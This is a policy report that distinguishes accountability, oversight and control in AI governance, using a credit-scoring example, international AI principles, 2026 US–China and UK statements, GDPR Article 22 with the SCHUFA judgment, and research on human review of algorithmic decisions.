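# Accountability, oversight and control in AI governance texts: how the terms are confused and how to separate them

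## What accountability, oversight and control mean

Lawmakers, standards bodies and companies use the terms accountability, oversight and control for the ways people keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems in check. The terms overlap in ordinary English, and drafters of official texts often write one where they mean another. Scholars of government and of company boards define them more narrowly. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to somebody who can judge it and impose consequences. Control is the capacity to steer or stop something, and oversight is watching and judging it from outside. A person can have any one of these without the others.

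Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring program from a software company, and an update from the company makes the program reject nearly every self-employed applicant. An analyst at the bank sees the rejections rise but isn't allowed to change the program. An engineer at the software company could restore the old version in ten minutes but receives none of the bank's figures. The bank's head of lending, who has never opened the program, signs the rejection letters and will have to explain them to the financial regulator.

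### Accountability: an actor and a forum

Much of the later literature, on AI as well as on government, builds on the definition in Bovens's 2007 paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Bovens, a Dutch public administration scholar, wanted to find out whether the European Union suffered from "accountability deficits", as its critics alleged, so he needed a definition he could test. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist.

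The actor must first tell the forum how it performed its tasks, what procedure it followed and what the result was. After a failure, it must also give reasons. Bovens requires that this account go to a specific forum and that the actor feel obliged to give it, so he does not count transparency as accountability. A company that posts its test results on a website is being transparent, but nobody in particular has the standing to ask it for a better explanation.

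Discussion comes next and turns a report into an account. The regulator asks the head of lending why the bank installed the update without testing it on self-employed applicants, finds the answer inadequate and asks again.

Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens agrees with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because that possibility separates answering to someone from volunteering information. He prefers the milder word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress for people. The consequence may be a fine, a criminal penalty, a minister's resignation or a ruined reputation, and it need not come from the forum. For example, an audit office may expose waste, and parliament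 may then put pressure on the minister.

In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies the definition to AI and takes the strict view that there is no accountability without a sanction. This view seems better for reading official texts, because reporting duties are easy to write and a report that nobody can act on doesn't help the people affected. Under the looser wording, if bad publicity counts as a consequence, nearly every well-known company is accountable to someone, and the word no longer distinguishes between companies. It therefore helps to ask each time what the consequence is.

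Accountability in this sense concerns decisions already made. Bovens leaves out consultation and public participation, which take place before a decision is made. He does accept that accountability can affect future decisions, since officials who expect hard questions change their plans in advance. But a duty to answer later does not stop a program that is already refusing loans, and can only give someone a reason to install a stop button beforehand.

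A forum also has to find the right actor, a difficulty Bovens discusses under its older name, "the problem of many hands". Many people contribute to a decision, and outsiders cannot tell who did what. The forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or the person at the top, who then deals with subordinates internally. It can blame any one member for everything, which Bovens thinks is hard to reconcile with modern ideas of guilt. Or it can judge each individual by their actual contribution, as disciplinary tribunals do with doctors. He considers this the fairest option, though it requires the most knowledge of what happened inside the organisation. With AI, the people involved often work for different companies, so a forum that wants to hold the organisation to account must still decide which one.

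Speakers often don't have this relationship in mind, though. Bovens's later article *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates accountability as a mechanism, the relationship just described, from accountability as a virtue, a good quality ascribed to an organisation or official. A chief executive who declares the firm "committed to accountability" is claiming the virtue, and a reader can accept that claim without knowing who may question the firm.

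### Control and oversight: the evidence from company boards

The most careful work on control and oversight concerns boards of directors. In a 1981 work on corporations, Herman defined control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", either directly or through influence on those who decide. He distinguished "literal control", the power to make key decisions such as what to produce and where to invest, from the narrower "power to constrain", such as a veto over appointments. Someone who can only switch a program off has the power to constrain it. In 2000, Kanda described oversight as "overseeing or monitoring others' activities and not doing things directly".

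Both definitions appear in Cullen and Brennan's *Differentiating Control, Monitoring and Oversight* (2017). They found that some writers on boards used the terms interchangeably. Kanda, for example, explains oversight in terms of monitoring. In another definition they quote, oversight means the board "must also control major compensation issues". They also reviewed thirteen earlier publications on the boards of investment funds, and most described the boards' job with two or three of the terms at once.

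Investment funds show why the choice of word matters. A financial firm such as Fidelity or Goldman Sachs, called the "promoter", designs a fund and typically sets it up as a separate company with its own board. The promoter picks the directors, and one of its own divisions usually manages the investments. The fund has no employees, and the board formally governs it. Cullen and Brennan held 25 interviews with 21 fund directors, most of them resident in Ireland, followed by a six-hour focus group. None of the directors described their work as "control". The promoter decided whether to merge or close a fund, and the board ratified the decision.

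Cullen and Brennan used this material to build a grid with two dimensions: how closely a party observes, and whether it can act on what it observes.

| | No direct action | Direct action |
|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | Monitoring | Control |
| Indirect observation | Oversight | Shareholder activism |

In this scheme, an overseer watches from a distance and can get results only through someone else. For example, a fund board that dislikes the investment manager's work has to persuade the promoter to act.

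The evidence consists largely of directors' descriptions of themselves, and a director with legal duties has some motive for describing a modest role. Cullen and Brennan also concede that their categories are ideal types and that practice is messier. But the fund has no staff and the promoter selects the board, however directors describe their role. US regulators require fund boards to negotiate fees hard and to approve the investment manager's contract every year. They call this "oversight" but expect something close to control. Investors who believe that boards meet this expectation may stop watching for themselves.

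Boards of other companies can also have the legal responsibility while somebody else has the power. Cullen and Brennan cite the London subsidiary of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, whose directors were responsible for the company but had no power over its cash. The subsidiary sent its spare cash to the parent company in New York at the close of every business day. On Sunday 14 September 2008, the directors realised that the parent would file for bankruptcy protection the next morning and that they had no money left to operate. British law then required the subsidiary to go into administration.

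Herman's definition of control applies to AI almost unchanged. Control is the capacity to start, limit, change or stop what a system does. Oversight needs a wider meaning than the one in the grid, because lawmakers often expect the overseer of an AI system to step in. In this report, it means watching and judging the conduct of a system or an organisation from outside its normal operation, with or without the power to intervene. The plural "controls" adds to the confusion, because in management standards "a control" is any measure that reduces a risk, including a training course. A company may therefore have many controls but employ nobody who can stop the system.

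Control and accountability also overlap. Bovens rejects a definition by the political scientist Arthur Lupia under which an agent is accountable whenever a principal "can exercise control over the agent". Orders, budgets and regulations all direct conduct without obliging anyone to explain anything. Bovens does call accountability one form of control, in the broad sense of having power over somebody. The financial regulator has that kind of power over the bank, since the threat of a fine affects how the bank behaves, but it may not be able to halt the credit-scoring program at a given moment. When a machine decides in seconds, this narrower ability to stop it is often what matters.

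### A confusion older than AI

The terms were already causing confusion in the 1930s, when the Roosevelt administration was expanding American government and academics argued over how to keep officials honest. Zumofen (2016), in *Public accountability*, describes the best-known dispute, between Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer in 1940 and 1941. Friedrich relied on professional standards, technical skill and the judgement of equally competent colleagues. Finer thought that only outside checks by legislators would work, and that officials left to check themselves would become corrupt. Both men used "responsibility" to mean roughly what people now call accountability. Finer's formula, that X is accountable for Y to Z, includes an actor, a matter and a forum, whereas Friedrich's inner sense of duty doesn't include a forum.

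By 2005 the word had changed and the trouble remained. Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, pointed out that President George W. Bush had demanded accountability both of elementary schools and of countries that support terrorism. He proposed to separate five meanings, which Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, gloss as follows:

- transparency: the organisation explains or accounts for its actions;
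- liability: it faces consequences that depend on its performance;
- controllability: another party can induce it to behave in a certain way;
- responsibility: it keeps to the law and to norms of behaviour;
- responsiveness: it attends to the demands and needs of the people it serves.

Koppell studied ICANN, the organisation that administers the internet's address system, and argued that an organisation suffers when people expect different things of it but call them all "accountability". He called this "multiple accountabilities disorder". The bank could easily have the same problem. A regulator who wants strict adherence to lending rules and a baker who wants a sympathetic hearing may both demand "accountability", and satisfying one can mean disappointing the other.

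Bovens objects that the five meanings of accountability do not belong on one scale. He sees transparency as a means to accountability, and responsiveness as a standard for judging an organisation. Controllability causes the most difficulty for AI. If it counts as a meaning of accountability, a promise of "accountable AI" could mean that someone can switch the system off or that someone must answer for it in court, and the drafter may never have decided which.

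Other definitions are still in use alongside the narrower ones. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations whose author counted 113 distinct conceptions of it. Translation adds to the difficulty. According to Bovens, languages including French, German, Spanish and Japanese have no exact equivalent of "accountability" that distinguishes it from "responsibility", and the French *contrôle* has a more restricted, reactive meaning than the English "control". International texts on AI have to be translated into several of these languages.

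Writers on AI have inherited this confusion. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies relevant to accountability for applications of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and concluded that the literature treats accountability as interchangeable with transparency, explainability or liability. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make the same complaint about "oversight" and "control" in regulation.

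### Responsibility and liability

Cranefield and Oren divide the two main uses of "responsibility" into forward-looking and backward-looking. The forward-looking sense is a duty to perform a task, as when the engineer is responsible for testing updates. The backward-looking sense ties someone to an outcome, usually a bad one, as when the software company is responsible for the refusals. Someone can be responsible in this second sense without being to blame. In an example they borrow from the public administration scholar Melvin Dubnick, two people meet on a bus because a third did not take the empty seat between them, and the two later marry. The third passenger is in a way responsible for the marriage, but nobody will demand an explanation from that passenger.

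Business managers distinguish responsibility from accountability differently. In RACI, a common planning chart, the "responsible" people do the work, and the "accountable" person is the only one with yes-or-no authority over it. "Accountable" here means having the power to decide, which is control, and the chart has no column for a forum.

Liability is a legal duty to pay, or to suffer punishment, for harm. It can exist without fault or control, as when an employer has to pay for damage that an employee caused at work. It can also be met without any explanation. If the bank pays the baker and admits nothing, it has met its liability, even though no one has learned why the program began to disadvantage the self-employed. Chaturvedi and colleagues call liability without accountability "punishment without proof". There can also be accountability without liability, as when a minister faces parliament,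 loses the argument and resigns without owing anybody money.

Cranefield and Oren think software itself could take part in accountability. They imagine rescue robots that explain a late delivery to a human operator, who then changes the rules the robots follow. This example includes the information, the questions and a correction. It is harder to picture a penalty for software, since a credit-scoring program has no salary or licence to lose. Kun writes of holding AI to account, but in the arrangement he proposes, the forum questions "a responsible party", which is a person or an organisation. This report uses "actor" in the same sense.

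### The people around an AI system

The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system and places it on the market, in the example the software company. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, here the bank. Chaturvedi and colleagues also describe "integrators", firms that may connect a provider's model to databases, tools and screens. In their account, no single party sees all of the system's behaviour. After release, the provider may change the model while the deployer changes the data it draws on, so the system may behave differently a few months after an inspection.

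A person can be "in the loop" or "on the loop" of a machine's decisions. A human in the loop must act before the process produces a decision. For example, the program recommends refusing the baker, but nothing goes out until a loan officer confirms it. A human on the loop can correct or stop a process that runs without them by default. In that case, the program refuses the baker and sends the letter unless the loan officer intervenes.

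Neither phrase specifies whether the loan officer understands the recommendation, has time to think about it, or will have to defend it afterwards. For example, an officer who confirms four hundred refusals a day is in the loop for each one, even if he or she has no time to think about them.

### Three questions

Three questions cut through most of this vocabulary, and they apply to every law, standard, contract, policy and incident from here on:

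1. Who can see what the system does?
2. Who can change or stop it in time?
3. Who must answer for it, to whom and with what consequence?

Control requires the ability to act in time. A bank committee that can withdraw the program only at its next quarterly meeting has no control over this week's refusals.

A person can have oversight, control or accountability without having the other two, because each depends on different things. Oversight, or seeing what a system does, depends on access to data and the knowledge to interpret it. Control, or being able to stop the system, depends on technical permissions and authority within an organisation. Accountability depends on a legal, professional or political duty to answer for the system. Different people usually assign these, at different times and often in different companies.

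| This party can or must | but | Example |
|---|---|---|
| see | cannot stop | The bank's analyst watches the refusals climb and has no permission to touch the program. |
| see | need not answer | A journalist uncovers the pattern with made-up applications and owes nobody an explanation of it. |
| stop | cannot see | The engineer could restore the old version but receives none of the bank's figures. |
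| stop | need not answer | A fund's promoter decides to close the fund, and legal responsibility rests with the board that ratifies the decision. |
| answer | cannot see | The head of lending first hears of the refusals from the regulator. |
| answer | cannot stop | Lehman's London directors had legal duties to a company whose cash left for New York every evening. |

Some of these separations are deliberate and useful, because an auditor who also ran the program would be auditing their own work. Separation does harm when nothing connects the parties, so that the analyst has nobody to call and the head of lending has no record to base an answer on. At the bank, a contract clause requiring the software company to act within an hour of the analyst's call would have solved much of the problem without changing any of the three people's roles.

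## International principles and leaders' statements

Governments began agreeing on common principles for AI in 2019, before most of them had any law on the subject. Four texts are still the usual reference points. A group of experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its *AI Principles* in 2019 and revised them in 2024. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, adopted its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in 2024. The Convention is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, while the other three texts are voluntary. All four call for both oversight and accountability, but they distinguish between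 the two in different ways.

### Four texts, four divisions

The EU expert group classed a good deal of control as oversight and described three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes, which the group thought impossible or undesirable in many cases. With a human on the loop, a person can intervene during the system's design and then monitors its operation, which is weaker than the usual meaning of the phrase. With a human in command, people decide when and how to use the system, whether to use it at all, and whether they can override it.

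The group also wrote a checklist that has developers identify the human in control, state when that person can intervene and say whether there is a stop button. A bank that completed it honestly would have found that its analyst had no control over the credit-scoring program. Accountability, the last of the group's seven requirements, covers audits, reports on negative effects, protection for whistleblowers and redress for people harmed. The group did not specify a forum for any of this, so a company could complete the whole checklist without showing it to anyone.

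UNESCO explains human oversight in terms of responsibility. Its section on oversight first asks member states to ensure that ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system can always be traced to a natural person or an existing legal entity. It then infers that oversight includes oversight by the public as well as by individuals. But someone can be responsible for a system without overseeing it, as when a bank's head of lending is answerable for a program they have never opened. UNESCO's section on accountability lists oversight, along with audits and impact assessments, as a means of achieving accountability, so UNESCO explains each term partly through the other. Its strongest statement on control is in the section on proportionality, which asks for a human to make the final decision if the effects are hard to reverse or a life is at stake.

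The OECD's fifth principle makes "AI actors", roughly everyone with an active part in a system's life, accountable for whether the system works properly and respects the other principles, as far as their role, the context and the state of the art allow. Respect for the other principles matters because the credit-scoring program might work as its designers intended and still treat the self-employed unfairly. But the principle doesn't identify anyone to whom AI actors must answer. The OECD's guidance goes further by distinguishing accountability from liability and describing an accountable organisation as one that can explain the reasons for its decisions and do better after a bad outcome. This description includes Bovens's account-giving but not his forum or consequences.

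In 2024 the OECD moved the duty to keep traceable records into the accountability principle, so that organisations can respond to inquiries. The revision also replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight" as one of the safeguards for human rights and fairness. A separate principle, on safety, covers the ability to override, repair or retire a dangerous system.

The Council of Europe's AI convention covers oversight and accountability in separate articles. Article 8 requires each state to have adequate transparency and oversight requirements, suited to the context and the risk. Article 9 requires measures to ensure accountability and responsibility for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Convention's official explanatory report interprets oversight very broadly, from supervisory authorities to certification schemes and ethical guidelines. It describes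 accountability as making those responsible answerable for the harm.

This is the clearest division of the four, and the only one that includes a forum. Article 14 requires states to give affected people enough information to contest a decision, and a way to complain to a competent authority. If the Convention covered the bank, the refused baker could complain to that authority. The Convention is weaker on control. States must consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but neither Article 8 nor Article 9 requires anyone to be able to stop a system that is already running.

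| Text | Who can see | Who can change or stop it in time | Who must answer, to whom, with what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | Monitors and auditors, if the company appoints them | The human in the loop or in command, if the company appoints one | The company, to no particular forum; redress for people harmed |
| UNESCO | Auditors and the public, as each state arranges | A human, for irreversible or life-and-death decisions | An identifiable person or legal entity, under whatever law the state has |
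| OECD | Whoever inquires, from records the organisations keep | Someone able to override or retire the system, where appropriate | AI actors, to nobody in particular; no consequence |
| Council of Europe | Supervisory bodies of each state's choosing | Nobody in particular | Those responsible, to national courts or authorities, under national law |

The middle column has the least in it. Drafters who write "oversight" can easily think they have covered control, because the word "overseer" suggests someone who could intervene. The EU AI Act later made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

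### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". His worry was that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human direction. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four proposed guardrails:

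- AI does what people want, and they "can tell when it is going wrong and step in";
- governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The slogan is about control, but only the first guardrail is. That guardrail is a good one because it links seeing a problem with being able to act on it, though it sets no time limit and leaves "we" undefined. The second omission matters because the engineers at an AI company are human, so a company whose staff could switch off its models at any moment would satisfy the slogan. Burnham also said that elected governments must shape AI's future. That is a claim about which humans should be in charge, and the same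 company might fail that test entirely.

The second guardrail is transparency and the third is oversight. Neither obliges a developer to defend its conduct to anyone who can impose a consequence. An independent expert who finds that a developer is managing its risks badly can report this, but the guardrail provides for nothing further. For now, participation is voluntary for companies. Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered them evaluations by the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. The fourth guardrail describes a hope about public opinion, and it is hard to see who would operate it.

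The same press release describes a cyber security bill under which operators of essential services must report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those who cut corners. That description specifies an actor, a deadline and a penalty, whereas the Compact's counterpart is that developers should be "quick to report incidents". It may be unfair to expect a draft treaty's precision from a press release, but the passage on the bill shows that British officials can write more exactly when they want to.

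A domestic AI law will not fill the gap soon either. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the British government wants international agreement before it introduces dedicated legislation, although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home. That agreement looks difficult to reach. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

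### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Eleven days before Burnham spoke, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and discussed some of the same issues. Their governments described the conversation differently.

Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, gave the American account in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes three versions of the agreement. In the first, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" ("SI", short for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). In the second, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and in the third, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version covers every military decision,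 the second only major actions, and the third only the launch of major operations. A drone that picks its own minor targets would violate the first version but might comply with the other two.

All three versions also rely on human involvement, which is weaker than control because an officer can be involved in a decision just by receiving a copy of the order. In the first version, the machine makes the decision and the human is merely involved in it.

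The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does use the word control. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua, the state news agency, attributes this to Xi alone, whereas it reports that "the two sides agreed" on other matters, such as an action plan for their relationship. The article doesn't mention military AI.

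The US government announced an agreement on human involvement in military decisions, while the Chinese government published its leader's wish for human control of AI in general. In these two accounts, the only source for the military agreement is what Bessent said. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes humans as being in charge rather than just involved, though the article's longer title adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. It is also unclear what humans are supposed to control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it.

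The two accounts barely answer the three questions. Under either account, neither country gains any view of the other's military systems. Bessent's version requires a human to take part in a launch, but does not require that person to have the time or authority to refuse. Neither government promised to answer to the other, or to anyone else, if a machine acted alone.

### Does loose wording help states agree?

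A serious case can be made for loose wording, because states have different courts and regulators, and different ideas of who should answer to whom. A text that named the forum and the penalty would suit some legal systems and exclude others. All 193 UNESCO member states, including China, adopted its Recommendation, which they would have been very unlikely to do if it had specified a regulator. The Convention lets each state choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies directly or to cover them through other appropriate measures. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign it.

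Nobody can breach the EU expert group's guidelines in a legal sense, and a state that ignores UNESCO or the OECD risks only criticism. A state that ratified the Convention and then did nothing would plainly be in breach of Articles 8 and 9. It would be much harder to prove a breach by a state that issued a voluntary code of practice and called it adequate oversight. The Convention has no court of its own, and states that disagree about its meaning must negotiate or settle the matter peacefully in some other way. The clearest obligation may be to report to the other parties within two years of joining, because a missing report is easy to prove.

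A breach of the Shenzhen agreement would be almost impossible to prove. If one side accused the other of letting AI launch an attack, the accused government would only have to produce an officer who had been in the room, and China could add that such a promise did not appear in its own account of the talks.

Loose wording does not reliably bring agreement either. In September 2024, nearly 100 countries took part in a summit on military AI in Seoul, which adopted a declaration on the need to "maintain human control and involvement" in actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Fortune (2024) reported that China did not sign the declaration, even though it was not binding. Two months later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported this from a White House statement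 and noted that the official Chinese summary echoed the point. Since China accepted much the same language in this bilateral meeting, the precision of the text was probably not what kept it from signing in Seoul.

The two countries have also agreed on things that an outsider can check. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a written list from Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, says that the two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. These promises are modest, and the channel doesn't oblige anyone to report an incident, but an outsider can check whether it exists and whether the exchange took place in November.

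This weakens the defence considerably. Rival states can agree on exact commitments if the commitments are small enough, so a text doesn't have to be vague for them to sign it. The Manchester Compact could keep the broad principle of human control, which governments can easily endorse, and add a few narrow duties, such as a deadline for reporting incidents and a named body to receive the reports. Washington may not agree even to that. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December.

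## Human review of automated decisions about people

Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement left open what a human has to do to be "involved" in a machine's decision. Much the same question has existed in European data protection law since 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Article 22 restricts decisions about people that a machine makes on its own. The restriction no longer applies once a human takes part, so its scope depends on what counts as taking part.

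### Article 22 and the nominal reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the example of automatically refusing an online credit application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

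A bank that wants to avoid this can, at little expense, have a loan officer confirm each refusal. The bank can then say that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, describes the word "solely" as a long-standing concern.

According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, regulators expect a reviewer who is allowed to reverse the result and knows enough to assess everything that bears on it, so a token review is not enough. But a bank officer who confirms four hundred refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and a baker who is refused cannot tell from the refusal letter how brief the review was. To prove that the review was a token one, the baker needs to know how the bank decides, but the right to that information applies only if the review was a token one.

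In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) describe companies that mention a "human in the loop" to make a system look good without explaining what the human does. They compare this practice to greenwashing and attribute part of the problem to the metaphor. In engineering, a control loop carries sensor readings in one direction and instructions in the other, so a human in the loop can change what the machine does. Someone "in the loop" in an office has only been copied on an email. A company can use the phrase truthfully in the office sense while letting customers assume the engineering sense.

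Wilson and colleagues' account of the GDPR is slightly too bleak. When a human takes part in a decision, people lose the explanation of its logic, but they can still ask for a copy of their own data. Wilson and colleagues also don't measure how common humanwashing is. The *ADM impact assessment* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gives some support to a milder version of their complaint. It reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

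The GDPR's terms can also mislead. A "controller" is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, even if no one there can stop a program in time. "Accountability" means the controller's duty to follow the data protection principles and be able to demonstrate that it does. This duty includes giving an account, and the main forum is the national data protection authority, which can impose fines.

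### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong.

SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods in broad terms. Citing trade secrecy, it refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

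The lender had formally decided to refuse OQ but could not explain the score, because lenders generally don't know what goes into it. SCHUFA, which did know, denied having decided anything. If only the lender's refusal counted as a "decision", SCHUFA did not have to explain its logic, and the lender might owe OQ an explanation it could not give.

She complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, came more than five years after her complaint. The judges took the three conditions of Article 22 in turn:

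1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
3. It must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

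The judges concluded that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Their main reason was the gap in legal protection that OQ had faced. They also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions to score people in this way. The judges left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute on scoring provided one, and that court had already expressed serious doubts.

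The solution puts the duty to explain on the party that can see how the score was produced. It does less for control, because a human at SCHUFA can correct OQ's score but can't grant her the loan. SCHUFA's duties also now depend on its customers' behaviour, since a lender whose staff actually weigh the score against other evidence may not be drawing "strongly" on it. An agency has no obvious way to know which of its customers do this.

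SCHUFA also argued that a court could check only whether the commissioner had handled the complaint properly. The CJEU rejected this and confirmed that courts can fully review a regulator's decision on a complaint. The regulator is a forum to which companies must answer, and it must in turn answer to a court.

The CJEU returned to trade secrecy in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The judges held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough. An agency that pleads trade secrecy must show the material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. SCHUFA's original answer to OQ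 would therefore no longer settle the matter.

### Forty-one policies on government algorithms

Public authorities use scores too, for example to decide which families to investigate for child neglect or which defendants to release before trial. For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) searched for recent legislation, academic work, news stories and vendors' documents, and kept the 41 documents that gave official instructions or guidance on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. These were 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court cases about two controversial American risk tools.

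Green sorted them by their central principle and found three types, from the least to the most demanding:

- restrictions on "solely" automated decisions, as in the GDPR;
- rules that officials must keep their discretion to depart from the algorithm;
- requirements for "meaningful" human input, as in a Washington State law on facial recognition.

The survey uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular result, such as a judge's decision whether to follow a risk score. The judge is part of the process and does not watch it from outside.

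Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies require, partly because they rely too much on the algorithm's advice. Second, the policies legitimise bad tools. An agency that wants to buy a questionable algorithm can answer its critics by promising that a caseworker will always make the final decision. This promise is easy to make and weakens the critics' objection. If the algorithm later harms someone, the vendor and the agency can shift the blame to the caseworker.

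The 41 documents are not a random sample, and almost a quarter of them concern two tools that were already notorious, so the numbers are weak evidence of how common each type is. Green's argument doesn't depend on how common they are, but it does depend on the first flaw, because if caseworkers could catch the errors, the agency's promise would have some value.

Green would replace this arrangement with "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing and provide evidence that any human review it proposes works. It would then have to publish the justification, and could use the algorithm only after public review and democratic approval. Green calls this oversight, but it includes a good deal of control, because somebody can stop a system before it harms anyone. But approval in advance would not have caught the bank's problem, which came with a later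 update.

### Nine jobs for one reviewer

A reviewer can also fail because nobody has decided what the review is for. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine roles that lawmakers and designers give to the human, often several at once. The right-hand column applies each to the bank.

| Role | Purpose | What the loan officer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias and results that don't suit the case | The applicant's file and the power to change the result |
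| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | A stop button and a way to lend without the program |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Knowledge of why the program refused |
| Dignitary | Respect the dignity of the person affected | Time to listen |
| Accountability | Take the liability or censure | A signature on the letter |
| Stand-in | Show that a human, or human values, played a part | Attendance |
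| Friction | Slow the process down | Permission to be slow |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | A salary |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Patience and a working telephone |

An officer with 72 seconds per case can fill the accountability, stand-in and warm-body roles. The safeguards in Article 22 seem to call for the correction and dignity roles, which need much more time. The "accountability" role also differs from accountability as Bovens defines it, because someone in that role can be censured for a decision they were never able to explain.

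Crootof and colleagues warn against what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they assume that adding a human to a machine combines the strengths of both. The human may instead get a confusing screen, poor training or a case handed over too late. Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the human and machine as one system, including the screen design, the training and the timing of handovers.

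### Do humans and AI decide better together?

Researchers have tested the assumption behind the trap many times. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results in a preregistered meta-analysis. Of 5,126 papers, it included 74, which reported 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment had to measure how well humans performed alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

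| Performance of humans and AI together | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Against humans alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks of creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where humans were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
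| The same, where the AI was better than humans | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

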